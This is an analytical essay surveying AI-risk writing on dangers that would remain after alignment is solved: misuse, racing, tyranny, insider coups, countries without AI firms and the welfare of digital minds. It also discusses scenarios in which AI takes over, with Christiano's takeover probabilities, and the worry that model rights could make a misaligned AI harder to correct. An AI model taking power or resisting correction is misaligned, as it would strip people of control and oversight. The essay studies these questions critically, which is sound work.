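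His pessimism came from how engineers train AI. Natural selection shaped people to spread their genes, yet people ended up with hundreds of other goals and no explicit wish to have as many descendants as possible. He expected training to produce AI whose goals differ from the training target in the same way. He didn't think alignment was impossible, and guessed that a textbook from sixty years in the future might make it look fairly simple. He feared that a carelessly built system would arrive first because an aligned one would take two years longer to build.

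He ranked the other problems accordingly. The "big big problem" was that nobody knew how to make a well-behaved AI. The "little big problem" was the arms race, in which one country might copy another's careful design and remove the safeguards. He called this "still a very large problem", but saw no point in discussing a race in which every competitor was building an unfriendly AI. In the 2013 race model, each team can choose complete safety, and without that option it would hardly matter which team won.

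A small calculation shows how much this ranking depends on pessimism about alignment. Let *p* be the chance that people solve alignment in practice, and *r* the chance that a leftover problem causes a catastrophe anyway. If there is no good future without alignment, the chance of a good future is *p*(1 − *r*). Suppose *r* is 30%:

| Chance of solving alignment | Gain from raising that chance by one point | Gain from cutting the leftover risk to 20% |
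|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 0.7 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 0.7 points | 9 points |

Work on the leftover problems helps only if alignment succeeds, so it has little value for someone who expects alignment to fail and a lot for someone who expects it to succeed. The choice between that work and alignment work also depends on how hard it is to make progress on each, which the table doesn't show.

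Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, applied the same reasoning to the question of whose values AI should have. In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they called the question "moot" because nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal. They wrote that it is a problem "we would love to have". They also thought that asking it too early was dangerous, because leaders who believe that the first country to build a superintelligence will decide what it does have a reason to race for it. In their view, the superintelligence would control the planet, whichever country built it.

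The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reported a blunter version of this reply, in which people who ask "aligned with whom?" are fighting over a poisoned banana. He granted that the question can divide people who ought to cooperate, and that it won't matter if everyone is dead. But he argued that keeping people in control is necessary for a good future and doesn't guarantee one, since some people, such as Stalin, would also be terrible to have in control.

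Carlsmith also found a problem in the alignment-first argument. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, so a very powerful AI with slightly wrong values could create a worthless future. One of his examples was a future without boredom, in which people replay the same perfect experience forever. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with that future. If small differences in values are ruinous, many people with unlimited power would ruin the future by one another's standards, and it matters enormously who controls an aligned AI. But if we can tolerate the differences between people, we may also be able to tolerate some errors in an AI's values. Carlsmith thought plenty of people would do far better than an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He also suspected the picture of one agent reshaping the universe was misleading.

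Yudkowsky set a low standard for success. In 2022 he wrote that he would accept an AGI that did one decisive piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that if anyone survived, alignment had been solved. By that standard the dictator with the obedient AI counts as a success, so his claim that alignment is nearly all of the difficulty is little evidence that the world would be good once it was solved.

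In 2018 Yudkowsky told Harris that he had much clearer ideas about the technical problem than about the social one. By 2025 he and Soares wanted an international ban on superintelligence, which would require states to agree, check each other's compliance and punish violations. Dafoe had been asking since 2018 how states could do this. Even people who put alignment first may therefore need the research on racing and verification, if only to gain time.

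### Leaving the rest to aligned AI

Harris raised a more hopeful possibility, that well-behaved AI would counter bad AI, much as security software deals with malicious code today. Yudkowsky didn't think this would scale, because people don't learn to defend against something smarter than they are by defending computers against malware. His objection is much weaker if the defenders have aligned AI as capable as the AI they face, and that AI might also help with treaties, laws and moral questions.

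Christiano relied on something like this when he spoke to the research group AI Impacts in 2019. According to the group's *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI's researchers counted alignment as a success only if it guaranteed that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence. Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences, most of them AI systems, in a position roughly as good as people's own. That generation might use its greater ability to solve the next alignment problem, or it might cope as people could, by agreeing not to build anything too dangerous.

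Paul Christiano compared aligning AI to breeding animals. He argued that it would be enough to breed a friendly animal slightly smarter than people, which could help breed the next, rather than one that would stay friendly through every future increase in intelligence. MIRI's researchers suspected that this process would fail over many steps, and neither side persuaded the other. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that people with aligned AI can copy a rival's methods of gaining influence, depends on the same kind of help from AI.

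Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition was much more ambitious. A superintelligence would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, wherever most of them would then agree. He and Soares suggested including all living people, because people who disagree could settle on that as the obvious default. This would solve alignment for humanity by leaving the moral questions to the AI. Yudkowsky didn't propose it for a first system, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as something to do only if you are "extremely confident" that you can align an AI with complicated targets.

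It also needs people's views to converge, which Carlsmith considered a convenient assumption that nobody had defended. Utilitarians who want to maximize happiness and those who want only to minimize suffering agree about nearly every charity today. But with unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse objected to the timing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argued that AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years, and that people can't always leave the resulting decisions to later AI. They asked readers to imagine the events of the past hundred years happening in ten. At that pace, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted a little over one day. Laws, elections and treaties would still depend on people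 working at their usual speed.

Their argument is strongest for decisions that determine who will control AI. For example, companies have to sign the Windfall Clause before any of them can foresee a windfall. A rule that military robots must obey the law, not only their commander, has to exist before an army depends on such robots. No later AI can fix these omissions if its operator benefits from them. The argument is weaker for questions that can wait, such as whether digital workers can suffer, as long as no rival forces a hurried answer.

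Good advice also doesn't guarantee good decisions. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post, imagines that people have built AGI systems that are intent-aligned with their individual users and can improve themselves. The only safe course may be for whoever has the first one to stop the technology from spreading. Even if their AI explains this, they might not dare to act, or might start a nuclear war by trying. If they do nothing, more and more people acquire such systems until someone uses one to cause a disaster, with every AI still helping and obeying its user.

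A world with few AI systems is hardly safer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their smartest few models, about ten minds will decide almost everything. He said nobody can currently choose the values of those minds, because alignment is unsolved. So he agreed with Yudkowsky that alignment comes first, but he did not treat the problem that follows as minor.

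### Ben Garfinkel's doubts about acting early

Ben Garfinkel, one of Dafoe's colleagues at FHI, questioned whether anyone had shown that work on these problems would do lasting good. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, he accepted that AI would probably change the world as much as the industrial revolution (Garfinkel, 2018). He denied that this alone was a reason to work on it, since an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to benefit people today could hardly have known what to do. He argued that people need leverage, which means finding something that could go either way and will then stay that way for a long time.

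Two of the three arguments Garfinkel examined concern problems that would remain after alignment was solved. One is that AI could cause instability, because countries may gain or lose power quickly, weapons may favour the attacker, and leaders may misjudge an unfamiliar technology. He found these worries plausible and important, but said that researchers had barely studied them, so nobody knew whether AI would be destabilising at all. The argument has a further gap for people who care mostly about the distant future. A war of ordinary size by historical standards would be dreadful for those alive at the time, but the world might recover.

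The other is lock-in. Some past decisions have lasted for centuries, such as the design of the US Constitution, and some religions have lasted for thousands of years. But Garfinkel found few such examples, and even fewer where anyone could have predicted which choice would turn out well. If someone fixes one part of the world in place while everything else changes, that part may no longer fit. He doubted that people would make any truly irreversible decision about AI soon, even if progress was fast.

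His talk does little to support the alignment-first view, because he was at least as critical of its arguments. They came mostly from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and hardly anyone had criticised them in detail. They often involved a single system whose abilities jump suddenly and which then receives a goal, such as making paperclips. But engineers usually give an AI system feedback while it slowly becomes more capable. They can also teach systems things that nobody can state precisely, such as how to recognise a face.

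Garfinkel admitted that his own interest had moved from accidents towards instability, and he suggested watching for what he called justification drift. If people keep working on AI while their reasons keep changing, they may be defending a habit. By that test, the growing interest after 2018 in problems that solving alignment would leave unsolved deserves some suspicion, although Garfinkel said his own change may have been sensible.

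A forum reply, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*, agreed that the case for existential risk from AI needed strengthening and lacked good critics, because sceptical researchers seldom thought it worth engaging with. Garfinkel returned to instability and lock-in, as well as the classic arguments about alignment, in a long interview for 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

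Later work filled some of the gaps he had noticed. Clifton's agenda explained in 2020 why well-advised states might still fight, and the 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups set out how a takeover might happen. Both describe mechanisms but don't estimate how likely they are. Garfinkel pointed out that the risk from nuclear war has a rough lower bound, because nuclear war has nearly happened before and he thought it would be difficult to be more than 99% sure that civilisation would recover. He knew of no comparable lower bound for AI.

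An audience member gave the best reply to Garfinkel's point about leverage, suggesting that AI differs from the steam engine because it solves problems itself. Garfinkel partly agreed. People might keep handing responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back, and that would be a real turning point. But if the handover took a thousand years, nothing anyone did in 2018 would have much influence on it. So his doubts about leverage depend partly on AI developing slowly, and Amodei's 2026 account of AI speeding up the development of its successors weakens them. Even if AI develops quickly, Garfinkel's worry about predicting which actions lead to good outcomes remains.

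Dafoe answered this worry in 2020 with the example of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his account helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee a dangerous arms race. But the attempt to put the bomb under international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on things nobody could have predicted, including espionage, quarrels over eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. Dafoe concluded that any blueprint written many years ahead will almost certainly fail, but that writing it produces people who understand the problem and whom leaders trust. He guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from such benefits rather than from its findings. This is a better answer than insisting that the arguments of 2018 were strong, but it is hard to test, and the most serious plan for controlling nuclear weapons failed despite the expertise behind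 it.

Garfinkel thought fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. He still considered both fields well ahead of most alternatives, since no other cause had a decisive argument either.

### Institutions as the main problem

In 2018, Dafoe held the opposite view from Yudkowsky. He claimed that the right institutions come close to being both necessary and sufficient for dealing with all four of his catastrophic risks, including misaligned AI. He thought that people could radically reduce the risks and perhaps eliminate them with such institutions, and that perhaps "nothing short of a technical miracle" would be enough without them.

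His reason was that all four are what economists call negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A company that spends an extra year on alignment pays the whole cost of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone on Earth and with later generations. On this view, a company left alone will do too little, so neglect of alignment is itself a political failure.

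Yudkowsky and Dafoe contradict each other less than their slogans suggest. Even with good institutions, someone still needs a method for training the AI, and companies won't necessarily use that method once it exists. They disagreed about whether the institutions or the training methods were scarcer.

In 2020 Dafoe was less inclined to name one decisive obstacle. He wrote that progress on managing competition can lower the burden on safety research, and that progress on safety research can lower the burden on managing competition. He also described three ways of imagining advanced AI to explain why thoughtful people weight the problems so differently.

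Many people who worry about the distant future imagine a superintelligence, a single agent far more capable than any person. If such a system may soon arise by rapidly improving itself, almost everything depends on the few groups likely to build it, so it makes sense to help them with safety research, security and a sound internal culture. The remaining governance problems are stopping these groups from racing and deciding who controls the resulting system.

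Others imagine an ecology of many AI systems, some resembling agents and others services or companies. Dafoe's examples were Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which machine minds displace people economically without any single moment of takeover, and Eric Drexler's proposal that AI will consist of many narrow services. Drexler thought these would be easier to make safe than one general agent.

Most economists and policy analysts see AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. On this view, even fairly ordinary systems could weaken nuclear deterrence, make surveillance cheaper or reduce workers' share of income. Dafoe thought the overall danger might be about as high as under the first view, but spread over many more scenarios, with existing governments, markets and alliances deciding much of the outcome. Aligning the most advanced system would remove only a small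 part of that danger.

Some of these dangers would make others worse without being fatal themselves. For example, a democracy whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts may handle a dangerous AI badly. Dafoe compared dangers of this kind to the causes of cancer, where persuading people not to smoke can save more lives than better chemotherapy.

One reader asked why a single field should cover both secret projects to build superintelligence and policies to protect equality, since experts on one may know little about the other. Another answered that nobody yet knew which problems were most urgent, and that people could specialise later. Dafoe gave some weight to all three pictures of AI and recommended a broad portfolio of research. He acknowledged that this breadth makes it harder to set priorities and decide what to leave out.

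### Numbers, and what they measure

The best-known estimates appeared in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
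| Other foreseen human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

The table is hard to use as evidence for the alignment-first view because the problems that alignment would leave unsolved are scattered through it. Unaligned AI, at 1 in 10, looks five times as dangerous as the row where an AI-enabled tyranny would most naturally belong, at 1 in 50. But a terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot's help belongs under engineered pandemics, and a war that begins because AI has found the enemy's submarines belongs under nuclear war. The 1 in 50 also includes dangers that have nothing to do with AI. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If the 1 in 10 were three times too high and the 1 in 50 three times too low, unaligned AI would be the smaller risk, at about 3% against 6%.

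A survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett (2021) compared the scenarios more directly. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several causes was. Three causes involved AI systems pursuing the wrong things, either suddenly or gradually. The others were misuse, war made worse by AI, and anything not on the list. Individuals disagreed widely, but as a group they rated the five named causes about equally likely, giving misuse and war each between a tenth and a fifth of the total probability.

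These researchers had chosen to work on the dangers of AI, and nearly half of those invited didn't answer. Still, the result counts against the idea that the field considered the problems left over after alignment minor. It doesn't measure how large the danger is. Someone who attributes 15% of the risk to misuse and 15% to war would put the chance of a catastrophe from either at 3% if they think an AI catastrophe is 10% likely, and at 18% if they think it is 60% likely.

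Neither Ord nor the survey estimated how much risk would remain if people solved alignment. Dividing one published number by another doesn't give the answer, because solving alignment would change the other figures too. Suppose that out of 100 possible futures, misalignment destroys 40 and tyranny ruins 12 of the remaining 60. If alignment were solved, all 100 would be exposed to tyranny, which would ruin 20 of them at the same rate. The rate might also change, because obedient AI could help both dictators and their opponents.

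Christiano came closest to estimating the remaining risk. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that failures of alignment reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. He called the figure made up, said he would give different numbers if asked again, and excluded most of the things people normally worry about. He also distrusted long lists of grave problems, because a hundred problems that each reduced the future's value by 10% would leave only about 0.003% of it. The same caution applies to adding up the problems that solving alignment would leave, since six of that size would remove almost half of the future's value.

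In April 2023 he published a fuller set of guesses, covering the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete:

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that people built takes over | 15% |
| AI that people built doesn't take over, but its successors do | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| People irreversibly damage the future in some other way | 15% |

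The last row includes permanent dystopia, unwise commitments and people driving themselves mad. The four rows add up to 46%, and slightly more than half of that comes from dangers other than an AI takeover. Of the 78% of futures without a takeover, about 31% go irreversibly wrong. The second row makes up nearly a third of the takeover risk, so it bears on his 2019 hope that aligned AI could deal with its own successors.

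These are one person's guesses, and avoiding a takeover isn't quite the same as solving alignment. People might avoid a takeover through control or restraint without solving alignment, and the remaining risk could be lower in that world than in one where every government and criminal has an obedient AI.

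## By 2020: which leftover problems were stressed and which were neglected

Christiano's guesses place about half of the danger outside an AI takeover, but by 2020 researchers had studied some of the remaining dangers far more than others. Tom Adamczewski noticed this early, while working at Dafoe's centre in Oxford. His *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) began with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argued that failed alignment is the main danger, that AI's abilities will probably jump suddenly, and that an existential catastrophe is therefore likely. This argument depends heavily on the jump. Without it, weaker systems would try to deceive people and get caught, engineers could correct faults by trial and error, and no single system would get far enough ahead of the others to take over.

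By 2019 people were making arguments that didn't depend on some of these claims. Christiano and Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, thought misaligned AI could gradually push human values aside. Others pointed to misuse, war between great powers and value erosion, none of which requires alignment to fail. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed, and he thought the harms they described were rarely existential in scale. He asked researchers to explain which arguments motivated them, because the answer affects which work is worth doing.

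According to one reader's summary, the essay also found it unclear why these dangers were specific to AI rather than common to any important technology. That reader thought the dangers deserved more investigation but had no idea how likely they were. Another reader doubted that opinion had changed much, and thought that plenty of people had feared the misuse of AI in 2010 and that the field had since admitted more of them. The same reader pointed out that fear of an arms race often depends on the sudden jump that the newer arguments were supposed to avoid relying on, because the jump makes being first so valuable.

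Many of the ideas in Adamczewski's essay came from Garfinkel, so the essay isn't independent support for Garfinkel's doubts. It also predates Clifton's agenda, the Windfall Clause and Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption.

### Five lists compared

Five works of the period cover several leftover problems at once, so it is possible to compare what each did with them.

The broadest treatment is the 2018 paper by Bostrom and colleagues on policy for superintelligent AI. They assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century and asked what governments and companies should then want. To avoid choosing between moral theories, they looked for changes of direction that people with different theories could accept. For example, someone who cares a little about equality and someone who cares a lot would still want different amounts of it, but the prospect of superintelligence might give both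 a reason to care more. They arrived at twelve aims, only one of which is AI safety.

Dafoe's agenda appeared the same year. In 2019 Wei Dai listed 26 possible sources of catastrophe, with about a line on each, and additions brought the list to 33 by the end of 2020. The other two works are the last chapter of Russell's *Human Compatible* and the 2020 report by Critch and Krueger.

The marks in the table follow three rules:

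- **Names** means that the writers mention the danger but don't explain how AI would bring it about.
- **Explains** means that they give at least one chain of cause and effect.
- **Remedy** means that they also recommend a particular rule, institution or line of research. A general aim, such as avoiding conflict, doesn't count.

Each work scores 1 for naming a problem, 2 for explaining it and 3 for offering a remedy, and only its highest mark for each problem counts. Dafoe's marks cover his introduction and his chapters on AI politics.

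| Leftover problem | Bostrom and colleagues | Dafoe | Dai | Russell | Critch and Krueger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | remedy | names | names | remedy | explains | 10 |
| Racing | explains | remedy | names | – | explains | 8 |
| Mistaken or manipulated judgement | remedy | names | names | – | explains | 7 |
| War and other conflict | names | explains | names | – | remedy | 7 |
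| Values or influence lost to competition | explains | explains | names | – | explains | 7 |
| Tyranny | explains | remedy | names | – | – | 6 |
| Unshared gains | remedy | explains | – | – | names | 6 |
| Dependence on machines | – | – | – | remedy | explains | 5 |
| Countries without AI companies | explains | explains | – | – | – | 4 |
| Seizure of power by insiders | names | names | names | – | – | 3 |
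| Mistreatment of digital minds | explains | – | names | – | – | 3 |

Misuse and racing received the most attention, and counting the specialised papers widens their lead. Racing had a mathematical model and a paper on how companies might cooperate, while misuse had a report with 26 authors. Unshared gains and war also rank higher when these papers are counted, because the Windfall Clause addressed unshared gains and Clifton's agenda addressed war.

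Misuse scored high, but its coverage was somewhat uneven. Dai's entry concerned people who deliberately corrupt other people's values. He did not add the danger that narrow AI might let many people build weapons capable of destroying the world until August 2021.

Slow loss of human influence received more attention than one might expect, given how recently it became a prominent topic. Three of the five works explain how competition could cause it, but none offers a remedy aimed at it. Its fullest statement came only with the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

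Another reader could assign several of these marks differently. For example, Bostrom and colleagues described a regime that would detect and stop anyone about to use a cheap doomsday weapon, and it is debatable whether this is a remedy or only an aim. Changing one mark could reorder the middle of the table, but it would not bring the bottom two rows near the top.

Writers who left a problem out didn't always think it unimportant. Russell discussed surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs in an earlier chapter. Critch and Krueger wrote that leaving an issue out was "in no way intended as an appraisal" of its importance. They concentrated on human extinction because it is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. This focus excludes a permanent tyranny in which people survive.

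Ord's *The Precipice* has no column because his estimates scatter these problems among other dangers.

### People inside the project

The three works that mention a seizure of power by insiders don't describe how one would happen. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that whoever controls the first superintelligence might gain enough of an advantage to determine the whole future. They didn't ask which people in the company would give the orders, or how those people would get past their colleagues, the police and the army. Dafoe imagined managers who find that their laboratory is close to superhuman abilities, but he mainly asked what advice to give them. Dai's list has one line about power concentrating among the people who oversee AI.

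The 2018 paper gives a good argument for preventing such a seizure of power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Since nobody yet knows who will build advanced AI, nearly everyone has a reason to agree now that power should stay widely spread.

Another of the paper's aims conflicts with this one. Bostrom and colleagues thought events might move so fast that governments would need to change constitutions quickly and impose worldwide rules much faster than a treaty could. The people most eager to use such powers might be the ones planning to take over. The paper also allows for slowing AI development instead, until ordinary politics can keep up, which would carry less of this risk.

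The intended audience may partly explain the neglect. Much of this research was meant to advise the leading laboratories, and several of the writers worked in one or had friends there. It is awkward to tell people that they may be the danger, though OpenAI said something close to this about itself in its Charter. A detailed account of how this could happen came only with the 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups.

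### Countries without AI companies

Bostrom and colleagues gave the clearest statement of what these countries stand to lose. They imagined a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds a superintelligence and it goes wrong, she dies with everyone else, without having been asked. They argued that fairness therefore requires that she get a share of the benefits if it goes well. They generalised this into a principle that people should be compensated for risks others impose on them, even if the harm never happens, because people who are killed can't collect damages afterwards.

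They also argued that such compensation might become cheap. An income of $40,000 a year for each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would cost about $304 trillion. For that to be only 5% of world output, output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one adjusts for prices, or about six doublings. On these assumptions, whether the rich are generous at all matters much more than how generous they are. The paper's term for this minimal generosity was "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

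The argument depends on how many people control the wealth. If thousands do, some of them will almost certainly be a little generous, but if only one person does, everything depends on whether that person is generous at all.

Dafoe treated the same countries as competitors. A company with more customers collects more data, which improves its AI and attracts more customers, so a few firms in a few places may capture most of the value. Countries without such firms worried about being shut out of the most rewarding part of the world economy. He expected some to respond with "AI nationalism", supporting their own companies and excluding foreign ones. He asked whether Canada, which had trained many of the leading researchers, could keep the benefits or would lose its talent to Silicon Valley, and whether states could negotiate a worldwide tax system to stop companies from playing them off against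 each other.

Neither work explains how the girl's government could influence the decision to take the risk. Money paid afterwards, from a windfall or elsewhere, doesn't give her country a say in whether a company goes ahead. A state with no AI companies has few ways to get a say, since it can't threaten to withhold anything the developers need.

### Digital minds

The welfare of AI systems themselves is the least developed problem in the table, although the 2018 paper discusses it at some length. Bostrom and colleagues used the term "mind crime" for computations that are wrong regardless of their effects on the outside world. The obvious example is a program containing a mind that can suffer and is mistreated.

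They thought this could happen long before AI reaches human ability, because many people already believe that animals can suffer and matter morally. It could also happen by accident. Engineers training an AI may make many half-finished versions compete, or start many copies with different settings and keep the best. Nobody knows how sophisticated such a system can become before people should stop being confident that it feels nothing.

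They gave several reasons to expect people to get this wrong. Policymakers have no experience of considering the welfare of software, and the idea may sound silly to them, as the first laws against animal cruelty did to many people. A digital mind runs unseen inside a chip and may have no face or voice to show distress. It is also unclear what would count as mistreatment, since something that would hurt a person might not hurt a digital mind. Finally, digital minds are easy to copy, so one operator could quickly cause enormous suffering. They found it plausible that most of the minds that will ever exist will be digital, which would make this one of the largest problems of any kind.

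Solving alignment might even make the suffering harder to notice, because an AI that wants only what its operator wants has no reason to object to its treatment. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that engineers might be able to build an AI as intelligent as a person but with no interest in avoiding servitude, and that using it as a servant might then not wrong it. Dai feared that people would answer moral questions of this kind too quickly and too conveniently.

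They also said that an ideal solution to alignment would let developers control an AI's internal computations as well as its behavior, so they could avoid wrongful computations without losing much performance. Operators could then prevent suffering, but they would not necessarily want to.

So the problem remains if alignment is solved as a method or in practice. Unlike misuse or tyranny, it might also remain if alignment is solved for humanity, because an AI that pursues what is good for people in general could still be made of, or surrounded by, minds that are not people. It would disappear only if people cared about those minds, or if "humanity" were defined broadly enough to include them.

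Granting digital minds rights would also cause problems. If a country with 50 million voters gave the vote to a kind of digital citizen, and a company could make a million copies of it every hour, the copies would have as many votes as everyone else after 50 hours. Bostrom and colleagues saw three uncomfortable options. The country could deny the vote to some beings equivalent to people, restrict the creation of new citizens, or let political power go to whoever can pay for the most copies.

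They suggested dividing a citizen's vote between her and her copies. If she makes three copies, each of the four has a quarter of a vote, so copying gains her nothing. The economist Robin Hanson proposed giving more votes to minds that run on faster computers, which would make it pointless to create many slow copies. But that would favour those who can afford fast computers.

Financial support raises the same difficulty. Many rich countries support children whose parents can't, but a state couldn't do this for minds that multiply in seconds. The result might be huge numbers of workers who receive just enough to keep running, work as hard as possible, and stop existing when they no longer earn enough to cover their costs. The paper suggests, among other things, that anyone who creates a mind should first set aside enough money to give it a decent life. Countries would have to cooperate on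 such rules, because businesses could move to wherever digital workers had the fewest protections.

Bostrom and colleagues thought that society might have to limit advanced AIs' freedom of thought, because an AI that imagined a suffering person in enough detail might actually create that person.

These are specific proposals about voting and population. On the mistreatment itself, the paper states only the aim of preventing or minimising it. Dai's list has one entry on mind crime. Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, didn't include mind crime among the four catastrophic risks in his own agenda.

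Developers started to act on the question several years later. In April 2025, Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare, and that August it let two versions of Claude end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Its 2026 constitution for Claude treats the model's moral status as uncertain.

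These steps require little of the company, so they are worth taking while nobody knows whether a model feels anything. But they don't address the hardest parts of the 2018 argument. One company's promises don't prevent another from mistreating its models, and they don't settle how many copies anyone may run or what those copies are owed. Interviews are also weak evidence of feelings, because a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has them. Stronger protections might conflict with safety, since an AI with a right not to be altered would be harder to correct if it turned out to be misaligned.

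### Neglected by whom?

Few people wrote this literature, so a problem missing from it could still have whole university departments studying it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that other scholars had begun to study autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, fairness in automated decisions and domestic regulation. Dafoe called the research on inequality and government extensive and active, and wanted his colleagues to review it and apply its lessons. By the time he wrote, economists had produced several forecasts of how many jobs automation would replace.

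This makes the low marks for inequality less worrying, but the outside research mostly didn't cover extreme cases. A study of how robots affect factory wages doesn't show what a government should do if labour's share of income falls close to zero, and research on police cameras doesn't show whether a regime could last forever. Korinek and Stiglitz were unusual among economists in asking how workers would live if machines could replace all of them.

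Dafoe also had a reason for not giving domestic politics more attention. He wrote that questions about inequality, surveillance and public opinion were generally less relevant if AGI arrived within ten years, presumably because slow social changes would have too little time to matter. The cases from 2026 in which people tried to use Claude to monitor dissidents suggest that surveillance, at least, can be a problem before AGI arrives.

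Digital minds and insider takeovers had much less help from other fields. Philosophers had written a little about the moral status of machines. Political scientists had long studied coups, but they hadn't considered armies or ministries made up of copies of one obedient program.

Computer scientists had their own reasons for neglecting these problems. Critch and Krueger observed that computing publications had no tradition of discussing the possible harms of new technology. They quoted a 2018 proposal that reviewers should require researchers to consider negative as well as positive effects, and followed it themselves by discussing the possible side effects of each of their 29 research directions. They also thought that science fiction about AI had put academics off the subject.

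The table leaves out the danger that public fear will lead to bad policy, because none of the five works emphasizes it. Dafoe's slides, posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list 20 political challenges from near-term AI, including alignment and "fearful backlash; clumsy policy". His agenda gives an example of how quickly public reaction can change government policy. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress on satellites before Sputnik, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was not very significant, but the launch still transformed American technology policy within months. A frightened public could push a government into a good AI law or a bad one, and the writers who wanted stronger institutions said little about how to tell the two apart quickly.

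### What later lists added

Seven years after Dafoe's agenda, Dafoe and other researchers at Google DeepMind listed four ways AGI could severely harm humanity: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2025). They concentrated on technical approaches to the first two. Misuse, once treated as a leftover problem, had become central to a developer's safety work, alongside alignment. This is partly because a developer can do more about misuse than about structural risks. A company can train its model to refuse harmful requests and can restrict who uses it, but it can't redesign the relations between states.

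The lists changed more outside the companies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from 2025, includes digital minds, ways of concentrating power, new competitive pressures and space governance among the challenges that fast AI progress would bring. The papers on coups and gradual disempowerment appeared within a few months of each other that same year, and they gave detailed arguments on two of the topics least developed in the 2018–2020 literature.

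The position of countries without AI companies has changed least. The arrangements of 2026, including Amodei's plan for pacing, the White House accord and the talks between the United States and China, centred on a few companies and governments. The girl in Azerbaijan still bears her full share of the risk, and her government has no part in these arrangements.
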